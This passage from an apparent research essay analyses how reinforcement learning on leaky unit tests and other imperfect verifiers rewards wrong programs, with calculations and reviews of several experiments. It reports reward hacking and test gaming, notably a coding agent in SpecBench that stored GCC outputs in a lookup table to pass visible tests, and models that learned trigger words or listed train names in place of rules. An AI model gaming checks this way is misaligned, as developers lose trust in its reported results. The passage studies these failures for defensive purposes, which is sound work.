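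The false-acceptance rate, by contrast, climbs towards 1 however low it starts, because its odds, F ÷ (1 − F), are multiplied by k. The tests are no weaker than before, but training has removed the wrong programs they can detect and left the ones they accept. A developer who measured this rate late in training might conclude that the suite was useless, even though it had helped raise the share of correct programs from 20% to about 75%.

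Mroueh proves that GRPO raises the "probability of success", meaning the probability of getting a reward of 1, above its starting value. In this example, about three quarters of each point gained in the pass rate is a gain in correctness, and the other quarter widens the gap between the pass rate and correctness.

### Easy and hard tasks

The same suite gives very different results depending on how often the model solves the task at the start. The table holds F at 8.25%.

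| Correct before training | Gap before training | Limit of the gap | Correct in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 points | 7.6 points | 92.4% |
| 20% | 6.6 points | 24.8 points | 75.2% |
| 5% | 7.8 points | 61.1 points | 38.9% |
| 0% | 8.25 points | 100 points | 0% |

Before training, the gap is nearly the same for a task the model solves half the time as for one it never solves. After long training, the gap ranges from under 8 points to 100. A mutation score does not measure c, so two suites with identical scores can produce very different gaps.

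The last row follows because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. Rad and colleagues make the same point about their model of training, in which a policy that never writes a correct program can't learn to write one. Such a policy can earn a reward only from wrong programs that the suite accepts.

A developer usually doesn't know c, but can observe the pass rate q. Since q = c + (1 − c) × F, the limit of the gap can also be written as

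F × (1 − q) ÷ [q × (1 − F)]

With q at 26.6% and F at 8.25%, this again gives 24.8%. The reweighted rate used for F had a 95% interval of 4.6% to 11.9%, so at this pass rate the limit of the gap runs from 13% to 37%. F also can't exceed the pass rate, because a suite that accepts 26.6% of all the model's programs can't accept more than 26.6% of the wrong ones.

### Resampling until a program passes

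A developer can use tests without training at all, by having the model write programs until one passes. Let d again be the probability that an attempt fails. The first passing program is correct with probability

c + d × c + d² × c + … = c ÷ (1 − d) = c ÷ (c + u)

In the example this is 75.2%, the same ceiling as in training. More attempts raise the chance that some program passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct. With at most five attempts, the model finds a passing program 78.7% of the time, and 19.5% of the final programs are wrong but accepted. Training with a k of 10 gives almost exactly the same result.

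Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling for a range of models. They selected programs with the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, then counted a selected program as correct if it passed the extended tests of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Weaker models had lower ceilings. For many of them, the ceiling was below the share of problems that GPT-4o solved at the first attempt, so no number of attempts would have let them match it.

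Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models tend to write fragile programs that pass because of gaps in the tests. That may be true, but a lower ceiling isn't enough to show it. When a model has a smaller c, a larger share of its passing programs will be wrong even if the tests catch its mistakes as often as a stronger model's. Comparing the models' false-acceptance rates would show whether the weaker model's mistakes are harder to catch.

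Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval show how the ceiling depends on difficulty. The model is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the set, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept 25% of its wrong programs. If that rate applies to both kinds of task, 3.6% of the programs that pass on easy tasks are wrong, compared with 62.6% of those that pass on hard tasks.

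The share of passing programs that are wrong stays the same from one attempt to the next on any one task, but it rises over the whole set because the easy tasks soon have a passing program and later attempts go mostly to hard ones. With these figures, 16.5% of the programs that pass at the first attempt are wrong, compared with 28.4% of all programs accepted after unlimited attempts.

This can make extra attempts harmful. On the hard tasks, 37.4% of passing programs are correct, so accepting one loses value on average if the harm from a wrong program is more than 0.6 times the benefit of a correct one. Assuming that computing time was free, Stroebl and colleagues calculated that the best number of attempts was never more than three when the harm was 0.7, 1 or 2 times the benefit.

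Something similar may happen in training with GRPO. A task gives no signal once all its sampled programs pass, so easy tasks stop contributing first. Updates then come increasingly from hard tasks, where a larger share of the passing programs is wrong.

### If acceptance were random

Rad and colleagues reach a much more optimistic conclusion about unreliable rewards. In their model, the true-acceptance rate is the probability that a correct program earns the reward, and the false-acceptance rate is the probability that a wrong program does. They prove that training drives the share of wrong programs to zero whenever the true-acceptance rate is higher than the false-acceptance rate. If the two are equal, the policy doesn't improve, and if the false-acceptance rate is higher, it gets worse. They define J as the true-acceptance rate minus the false-acceptance rate. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter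 model on Python problems with artificial errors in the reward, the direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted.

In the example, the suite accepts every correct program and 8.25% of the wrong ones, so J is 0.9175 and training should succeed completely. According to Rad and colleagues, errors in the reward mainly slow learning, by a factor of about 1 ÷ J, so the false acceptances would only increase the number of training steps by about 9%. The three-group calculation instead predicts that almost a quarter of the final programs will be wrong.

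The two predictions differ because the 8.25% means something different in each. Rad and colleagues assume that every wrong program has an 8.25% chance of passing at each attempt. In their experiments, they determined whether each program was correct and then changed the reward at random with fixed probabilities. A fixed test suite, however, accepts some wrong programs every time and others never, so 8.25% is the probability that a sampled wrong program is one the suite accepts.

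GRPO's advantages show what this does to learning. In both cases, 26.6% of programs pass and the standard deviation of the reward is 0.442.

| Program | Average advantage if acceptance is random | Advantage with a fixed suite |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.66 | +1.66 |
| Wrong, and accepted by the fixed suite | −0.42 | +1.66 |
| Wrong, and rejected by the fixed suite | −0.42 | −0.60 |

If acceptance is random, each wrong program is sometimes accepted, but over many attempts it earns less reward than average, so training makes it less likely. With a fixed suite, a wrong program that passes always earns the same reward as a correct one. The average advantage over all wrong programs is −0.42 in both columns. J depends only on such averages, so it has the same value in both cases.

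Even random errors may do lasting harm in practice, since *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that extra computation didn't close the gap they caused.

The condition for success in Rad and colleagues' theorem still holds during training with a fixed suite, but it no longer guarantees success. At k = 10, the false-acceptance rate is 47.3% and J is 0.527. At k = 100, J is 0.1. J approaches zero but never becomes negative, and learning stops because almost no program fails any more.

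### Training without a KL penalty

The share of passes that are wrong stays constant because, with the KL penalty, training multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor. Rad and colleagues observe that recent work with GRPO often omits the penalty, and their equations for that case give a different result.

They group programs that solve a task in the same way into "modes" and give each mode its own adjustable score. The model writes common modes more often, so these get more updates. Among modes with the same reward, let yᵢ be the share of mode i. Its growth rate is proportional to

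yᵢ − (y₁² + y₂² + …)

Modes whose share is above the sum of the squared shares grow, and the others shrink. If one mode starts out more common than the rest, it eventually takes over. Rad and colleagues apply this to correct modes, but with a fixed test suite it applies to all modes that pass, including wrong ones.

Suppose the correct programs in the example fall into four modes with a probability of 5% each, and the accepted wrong programs all fall into one mode with a probability of 6.6%. Among passing programs, each correct mode then has a share of 18.8% and the wrong mode has 24.8%. The sum of the squared shares is 20.3%, which is above each correct mode's share but below the wrong mode's, so the wrong mode grows at the expense of all four correct ones. The table continues the calculation, assuming that the rejected programs are spread over many rare modes.

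| Pass rate | Wrong share of passes | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| 26.6% (start) | 24.8% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 36.5% | 31.8% |
| 90% | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| 99% | 98.9% | 1.1% |

The share of correct programs rises to about 32% and then falls almost to zero, while the pass rate keeps improving and J stays positive.

The result reverses if all the correct programs belong to one mode with 20% probability. That mode then takes over and the accepted wrong programs disappear. The false-acceptance rate starts at 8.25% in both cases. It measures the total probability of the accepted wrong programs relative to all wrong programs, but the outcome also depends on how concentrated they are.

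This model is a simplification, because a language model has no separate score for each way of solving a task, and an update that favours one program also changes the probability of many others. Training also usually stops long before one way of solving the task dominates. In Zhang's experiments, which had no KL penalty, the share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed flat in two model families and fell in a third.

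### Correcting the reward

If a developer knows roughly how often the suite accepts wrong programs, it is tempting to use that number to correct the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to correct for unreliable rewards. The first, called backward correction, takes the false-acceptance rate F and the false-rejection rate G (the probability that a correct program fails) and replaces the observed reward R with

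corrected reward = (R − F) ÷ (1 − F − G)

With F at 8.25% and G at zero, the corrected reward is 1 for a passing program and −0.09 for a failing one. If the tests accepted wrong programs at random, a wrong program would get 1 in 8.25% of attempts and −0.09 in the rest, for an average of zero, its true reward. A correct program would always get 1, so the corrected reward would equal the true reward on average for every program.

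With a fixed suite, the accepted wrong program always gets 1 and the rejected one always gets −0.09. The average reward over all wrong programs is still zero, but no single wrong program gets zero. The correction changes the difference in reward between passing and failing, but the two programs that both pass still get the same reward.

GRPO removes even the change in size, because subtracting the group's mean cancels any constant added to the rewards and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any positive factor. In a group of sixteen programs with four passes, the advantages are +1.73 for a pass and −0.58 for a failure, with or without the correction. Cai and colleagues point this out and therefore apply the corrected values directly, without dividing by the current group's standard deviation.

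Their second method, forward correction, needs only the false-rejection rate G. It gives a passing program a weight of G and a failing one G − 1. If G is zero, passing programs get 0 and failing ones get −1, so the update only lowers the probability of failing programs. The probability they lose goes to the passing programs, including the wrong ones. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also treats reward errors as random flips and estimates how often they occur.

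Corrections of this kind cannot distinguish a correct program from an accepted wrong one. Each method calculates the new reward from the observed reward and some fixed rates, and both programs have an observed reward of 1, so they receive the same new reward. Distinguishing them requires new information about the programs themselves, such as the result of another test.

Cai and colleagues assume that errors don't depend on an answer's content, and acknowledge that a bias remains otherwise. In one of their experiments on mathematics problems, both corrections helped even though the errors depended on the answer's format and were determined by a fixed calculation on its exact text. Resubmitting an identical answer would therefore give the same result, but rewording it would amount to a new random draw, so the model had no wrong method it could repeat for a reliable reward. Unit test results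 don't depend on wording, so `return max(xs[:2])` will still pass every test of `largest` if someone renames its variables or rewrites it as a loop.

The formula is more useful for estimating correctness than for changing the reward. Applied to the pass rate before training, it gives (26.6% − 8.25%) ÷ 91.75% = 20%, which is the true share of correct programs. But it becomes inaccurate if the developer keeps using the original F during training. With a k of 10, the pass rate is 78.4% and the formula gives 76.4%, although only 58.9% of the programs are correct. The developer would need to measure F again using wrong programs from the current model.

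### Averages and the worst case

A policy that writes only correct programs and a policy that writes only one accepted wrong program both have an average reward of 1, so which one training produces depends on the starting policy and the details of training. In the example, a policy that writes only correct programs, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of ln(1 ÷ 0.2) = 1.61 from the starting policy, compared with ln(1 ÷ 0.066) = 2.72 for one that writes only the accepted wrong programs. Keeping both groups in their original proportions gives the smallest divergence, 1.32, which is why training with a KL penalty preserves the mixture.

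Training can find a wrong program that passes the tests even if such programs are rare at the start. Suppose the model never solves a task, but the tests accept one in a thousand of its wrong programs, a false-acceptance rate of 0.1%. A group of sixteen programs then has a 1.6% chance of containing one that passes. If training returns to the task 100 times and the policy hasn't changed in the meantime, the chance of finding at least one is 80%. When one appears, it is probably the only passing program in its group, so it gets a very large advantage of +3.87.

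A suite must therefore reject nearly all wrong programs to keep the gap small on hard tasks. If the model starts at 20% correct, F must be at most 0.25% to keep the limit of the gap within 1 point. By the rule of three, the suite would have to reject all of about 1,200 randomly drawn wrong mutants to show this with 95% confidence. If the model starts at 5% correct, F must be at most 0.05%, which takes about 5,600 mutants to show. Many reference solutions are too short to produce that many.

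These sample sizes also assume that the mutants represent the model's errors. In the earlier example, where a quarter of the model's wrong programs had errors that no mutation operator produces, F could be from 6.2% to 31.2%. On a task with 20% correct programs, that puts the gap before training between 5 and 25 points, and its limit between 20 and 56 points.

The error can be very large. In the `largest` example, the fourth test lowered the acceptance rate for mutants to zero but left the rate for the model's own wrong programs at 75%. The gap estimated from the mutants is therefore zero at every stage of training. If the model writes a correct program 20% of the time, the true gap is 60 points before training starts, and with a KL penalty it rises towards 75.

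## What training experiments show about falsely accepted programs

In theory, training removes wrong programs if the reward accepts them at random, but not if it accepts the same ones every time. Most experiments on this question add errors to an accurate reward, which lets the researchers control which wrong answers it accepts. Zhang's study instead trained models using a widely used set of tests that already accepted some wrong programs.

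### Errors redrawn at every attempt

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems. The reward was the fraction of a problem's three tests that a program passed. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they randomly chose whether to reverse every test result for the whole group of programs. At a noise rate of 20%, they reversed the results for one group in five.

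Models trained without noise scored 89.0% on 90 other problems, averaged over two late checkpoints. The average stayed within 1 point of that at noise rates up to 20%, was about 2 points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40% and above. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so the real loss could be larger than 1 point.

This kind of noise is mild because swapping all the results in a group reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If p is the noise rate, the average update is (1 − 2p) times the clean one. At 20% noise, the average update is 60% of its clean size and still favours the better programs.

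With 10% noise, reversing whole groups gave a final score of 88.3%, compared with 88.4% without noise. At the same rate, reversing the results of individual programs or individual tests seemed to do more harm, giving 86.3% and 85.2% respectively, but these two figures come from only two runs each.

Plesner and colleagues point out that noise redrawn each time doesn't represent a persistent blind spot. In the experiment that came closest to testing one, they replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model finished at 86.9%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the reward from the judge rose. These were single runs, and the two judges differed in both how often they erred and the kinds of errors they made. The final scores came from MBPP's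 own tests, so they don't show when a wrong program passes those tests.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports a less encouraging result for smaller models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and added false acceptances and false rejections to the reward. Sampling more attempts per question didn't close the resulting gap in accuracy, and further increases brought much smaller gains. The researchers varied the number of attempts rather than the length of training, so much longer training could still close the gap.

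In the same study, false rejections lowered accuracy faster than false acceptances did. This may be partly because the same error rate affects different numbers of answers. If a model gets 80% of questions right, rejecting a tenth of its correct answers makes 8% of the rewards wrong, while accepting a tenth of its wrong answers makes only 2% wrong.

### Errors that follow a rule

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that follow a fixed rule. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a computer can check the answer exactly. They trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and measured how often a single attempt at a new question was right.

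| Error in the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

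Rejecting a common format did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid that format. Accepting near misses did much more harm than accepting half of all wrong answers at random. By about step 50, the false-acceptance rate for near misses had risen to almost 100%. Nearly every attempt then earned the reward, which left almost no differences in reward to learn from. The three-group calculation predicts the same rise.

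The two trigger words had very different effects because models learned different habits along with them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly correct working, while those rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code and then made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues calculate each answer's advantage using the exact reward, then average it over the answers that contain a trigger. They call this average the trigger's "conditional advantage". A positive value means that answers containing the trigger are right more often than average. They trained about 60 models, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger.

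| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but the untrained model wrote "reason step by" about twice as often as "Let me verify". Rewarding "reason step by" taught the model to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" became rarer during training, and the model learned to answer correctly without it. The outcome depended on both how common the rewarded phrase was at the start and how often it led to wrong answers.

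Another experiment shows that a reward with a lower initial false-acceptance rate can lead to a worse result. The researchers halved the range of accepted near misses, so that the reward accepted them only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This reward accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because a one-sided reward steadily pushes the model towards overestimating or underestimating.

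The researchers also made the triggers less reliable. When "python" earned the reward for a wrong answer only 80% of the time, training was much slower but neither model collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. A correct answer always earned the reward, so it was worth more on average than a wrong answer with the trigger. By contrast, a wrong program that passes a fixed suite of unit tests earns the same reward as a correct one.

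Giving accurate rewards on some steps also helped. Using the exact check on one step in ten mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required it on every second step. With code, a developer might run a much larger test suite on some steps, although that suite would also have gaps.

### Training on MBPP's original tests

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B with two rewards. One required a program to pass the original MBPP tests, about three per task. The other required it to pass the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task, instead of the original ones. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training tasks, the groups of eight programs and the 400 steps. Zhang did five runs with different random seeds for each reward and specified the main analysis in advance.

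The original tests inflated the reward but did little measurable harm to the model's ability. For the Qwen model, 58.8% of programs earned the reward with the original tests and 50.4% with the extra tests. On 292 held-out tasks, all scored with extra tests, the models trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained on the original tests. The 90% interval for this difference, from -0.42 to 0.74 points, is well within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang set in advance as acceptable.

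That margin was wide, because neither reward improved the model much. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on the HumanEval+ tasks. The overall gain was about 2 points, so a gap of 0.74 points would be more than a third of it, and a gap of 1.5 points would be most of it.

Training on the original tests might do more harm on held-out tasks that resemble the leaky training tasks. Zhang found some sign of this for Qwen, with a gap of 1.6 points on held-out tasks whose original tests were leaky. For DeepSeek-Coder, the gap was 1.4 points in the opposite direction, so the results are inconsistent.

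### The audit before training

Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from each model and calculated the task's leakiness, which is the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. Tasks with higher leakiness also tended to have a higher share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests during training. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.80 for Qwen, 0.81 for DeepSeek-Coder and 0.70 for Llama. Adjusting for task difficulty lowered Qwen's correlation only to 0.79.

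Both rankings use the share of passing programs that are wrong, counting a program as wrong if it fails the extra tests. Zhang measured this share twice, with the same tests and tasks and a model that had changed little in between. The correlation therefore shows that the ranking was stable over this much training, but not that a different measure, such as a mutation score, would predict which tasks reward wrong programs.

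The audit ran the tests on the model's own programs instead of mutants, which avoids any mismatch between the errors that mutation operators introduce and those the model makes. To predict from mutants what share of passing programs are wrong, a developer would also need to know how often the model solves each task.

Sixteen programs per task are too few to show that a task's tests accept no wrong programs. During training, wrong programs were accepted on 74 tasks where the audit had found no false acceptances. When the audit found none, it had typically checked about 14 passing programs, and finding no wrong programs among 14 is consistent with a true share of wrong programs as high as 19%. The audit was better at finding the tasks with the most false acceptances. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of all false acceptances, although some of the extra tests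 would need repair too.

### Several percentages for the same programs

Zhang's figures for Qwen describe the same false acceptances as shares of different totals.

| Programs counted | As a share of | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the original tests, failed the extra ones | All programs written in training | 8.8% |
| Passed the original tests, failed the extra ones | Rewarded programs | 15.0% |
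| The same, on the 77 tasks flagged by the audit | Rewarded programs on those tasks | 45.9% |
| The same, on the other 173 tasks | Rewarded programs on those tasks | 2.1% |
| Confirmed as wrong by a later audit | Rewarded programs | 7.1% |

Zhang's other figures fit only if the 8.8% is a share of all programs, although Zhang describes it in one place as a share of rewarded programs. Since 58.8% of programs earned the reward, 8.8% of all programs is 15.0% of the rewarded ones, which agrees with Zhang's reported range of 14.5% to 15.2% over training.

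The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong programs that earn the reward, which none of these percentages measures. If we count every program that fails either suite as wrong, 50.0% of the Qwen model's programs were wrong, and 8.8% of all its programs were wrong but earned the reward, so the pooled false-acceptance rate is 17.6%. Counting only the confirmed errors as wrong would lower it to about 9%.

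The confirmed figure comes from checking all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests. Zhang first tried labelling small samples, but in one check of 20 programs labelled wrong, 6 were not clearly wrong. Zhang then wrote explicit rules for excusing a failure and applied them to every program. The share confirmed as wrong fell from 68.84% under the first set of rules to 59.91%, and finally to 47.57%.

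Many of the excused failures came from faulty extra tests. In one task, about the longest run of capital letters, 48 of the 102 extra tests had wrong expected outputs because a buggy reference solution had generated them. For "Aaa", the expected output was 0 instead of 1. Another task specified whole numbers, but three tests used decimals, and Zhang excused all 97 programs that had failed. Other programs were correct but too slow for the large inputs in the extra tests.

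If every task counts equally, the average share confirmed as wrong is 80.8% instead of 47.57%. The averages differ because some of the tasks with the most rewarded failures had faulty extra tests. The 47.57% figure is the better measure of how much reward went to wrong programs because it counts each rewarded program once. The corresponding shares for DeepSeek-Coder and Llama were 45.4% and 62.8%, but the Llama programs had the least thorough audit.

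The final figure may understate how many rewarded programs were wrong. Each new rule could only reduce the number of failures that counted, so rules that were too lenient would make the share too low. The audit also left out programs that passed both sets of tests, and some of those may be wrong too.

### Why the share of rewarded errors stayed flat

The share of Qwen's rewarded programs that failed the extra tests hardly changed during training, averaging 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. It was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek-Coder. These results fit the reweighting calculation, in which the share of passing programs that are wrong stays constant on each task. But that calculation assumes a KL penalty, and Zhang trained without one. Without a penalty, the model of competing modes predicts that this share eventually rises on some tasks and falls on others.

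The experiment can't show which of the two predictions is right because each of the 250 tasks came up only about three times in a run. The 2,821 programs were 8.8% of the total, so the five runs produced about 32,000 programs, or 16 per step. Each task got a group of eight programs, so each step covered two tasks.

Zhang also trained DeepSeek-Coder and Llama for 800 steps, with three runs for each reward, and again found no growth in false acceptances. The DeepSeek-Coder runs could probably have detected a rise of 0.43 percentage points per 100 steps, but for Llama the rise would have had to be about 1 point per 100 steps. DeepSeek-Coder's rate of passing both sets of tests grew by about 6 points over the 800 steps. A rise of that size, such as from 40% to 46%, gives a factor k of only about 1.3 in the reweighting calculation. In the earlier example, that would raise the false-acceptance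 rate from 8.25% to 10.5%, compared with 90% when k is 100.

Even so, the training signal favoured wrong programs on some tasks. For Qwen, in 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program failed the extra ones. All the positive advantage in those groups therefore went to wrong programs.

Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made rather than teaching them new ones. To check this, Zhang sampled the untrained models again on 11 tasks with persistent false acceptances. On 9 of them, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' falsely accepted programs as among the trained models'. Other ways of combining the three models' results give 7 or 10 tasks.

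Zhang also notes that on the task with the most persistent false acceptances, all 55 confirmed wrong programs had different code. This is weaker evidence that the models hadn't settled on one mistake, because programs with different code can behave identically, and on that task all the trained models' falsely accepted programs gave the same characteristic wrong output.

### Shortcuts that no small edit would produce

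The wrong programs in Zhang's study looked like real attempts to solve the problem, but in other experiments optimization produced answers of a completely different kind from the intended solution.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles in which a model sees a description of several trains, is told which ones go east, and has to write a logical rule that explains why, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual check runs the model's answer on the same trains, so a model can pass by writing "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east" and so on, without finding any rule.

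To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and ran the check again. A real rule still works because it refers to properties such as colour, but a list of the old names fails. The researchers then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary check as its reward and the other with the check that uses new names.

In the run trained with the ordinary check, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. The score on the ordinary check then kept rising while the score on the other check levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. If the researchers had stopped at step 200, they would have found nothing wrong with the ordinary check. The copy trained with new names never developed a gap. The two runs differed only in the reward, but each was done only once.

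Mutants of the correct rule would be unlikely to expose this weakness, because no single small edit turns a rule about colours into a list of names. A mutation operator might replace "red" with "blue" or delete a condition, and the ordinary check would catch the mutant whenever it put a train in the wrong group. The check could therefore have a high mutation score and still accept a list of names for every puzzle.

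*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, found without training a model. The benchmark has 30 large programming tasks, with reference solutions of 1,500 to 110,000 lines. Coding agents can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. In one task, the agent Codex had to write a C compiler. It compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler, GCC, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Codex's "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

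The same run had earlier produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure, AIDE, compares candidate programs by their visible test scores, so it chose the lookup table. No mutation of a working compiler would resemble the lookup table. The agent could see the tests and run them repeatedly, which a model in ordinary reinforcement learning often can't do.

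Deliberate cheating of this kind was rare in *SpecBench*. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its code for grouping results couldn't use columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues count any difference between the visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, but such a program may be unfinished.

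These gaps grew with task size. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Adding more visible tests didn't reliably narrow the gap. Tests that combined features cut it from 35 to 9 points for the database task, but wider test coverage raised it by 25 points for the C compiler.

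A developer can also search for shortcuts before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the reward, which means running it on many generated answers to find wrong ones it accepts. The paper considers, for example, a reward that treats a program's printed output as proof of correctness. Generated answers can include a program that only prints the expected output, but a small edit to the reference solution would rarely produce such a program.

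### Scale, task and training time

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so none of them isolates the reason for their different results.

| Study | Model | Task | Optimization | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Short Python functions | 400 to 800 steps | Share of rewarded errors flat or slightly lower |
| Egashira and colleagues | 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | Arithmetic | 250 to 500 steps | Plateau or collapse with some rules |
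| Helff and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | Logical rules | About 500 steps | Shortcut spreads after step 250 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Large coding agents | Whole software systems | Search among candidates | Occasional cheating, large gaps on long tasks |

Model size alone can't explain why Zhang saw no growth, because Qwen3-1.7B is only slightly larger than Zhang's models and collapsed when the reward accepted "python". The number of steps can't explain it either, because near misses took over within about 50 steps in the arithmetic experiment.

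A more likely explanation is how often a model can practise the same shortcut. The word "python" earned the reward on every arithmetic question, and a full run had 32,000 questions. Listing the trains also works on every puzzle. A gap in the tests for one Python function usually helps only with that function, and each function came up about three times in Zhang's 400-step runs.

If this explanation is right, false acceptances should increase when a developer trains repeatedly on a small set of tasks. Repeating Zhang's experiment with 25 tasks instead of 250 would test this. With the same number of steps, each task would come up about 32 times, giving the model ten times as much practice with each gap in the tests.
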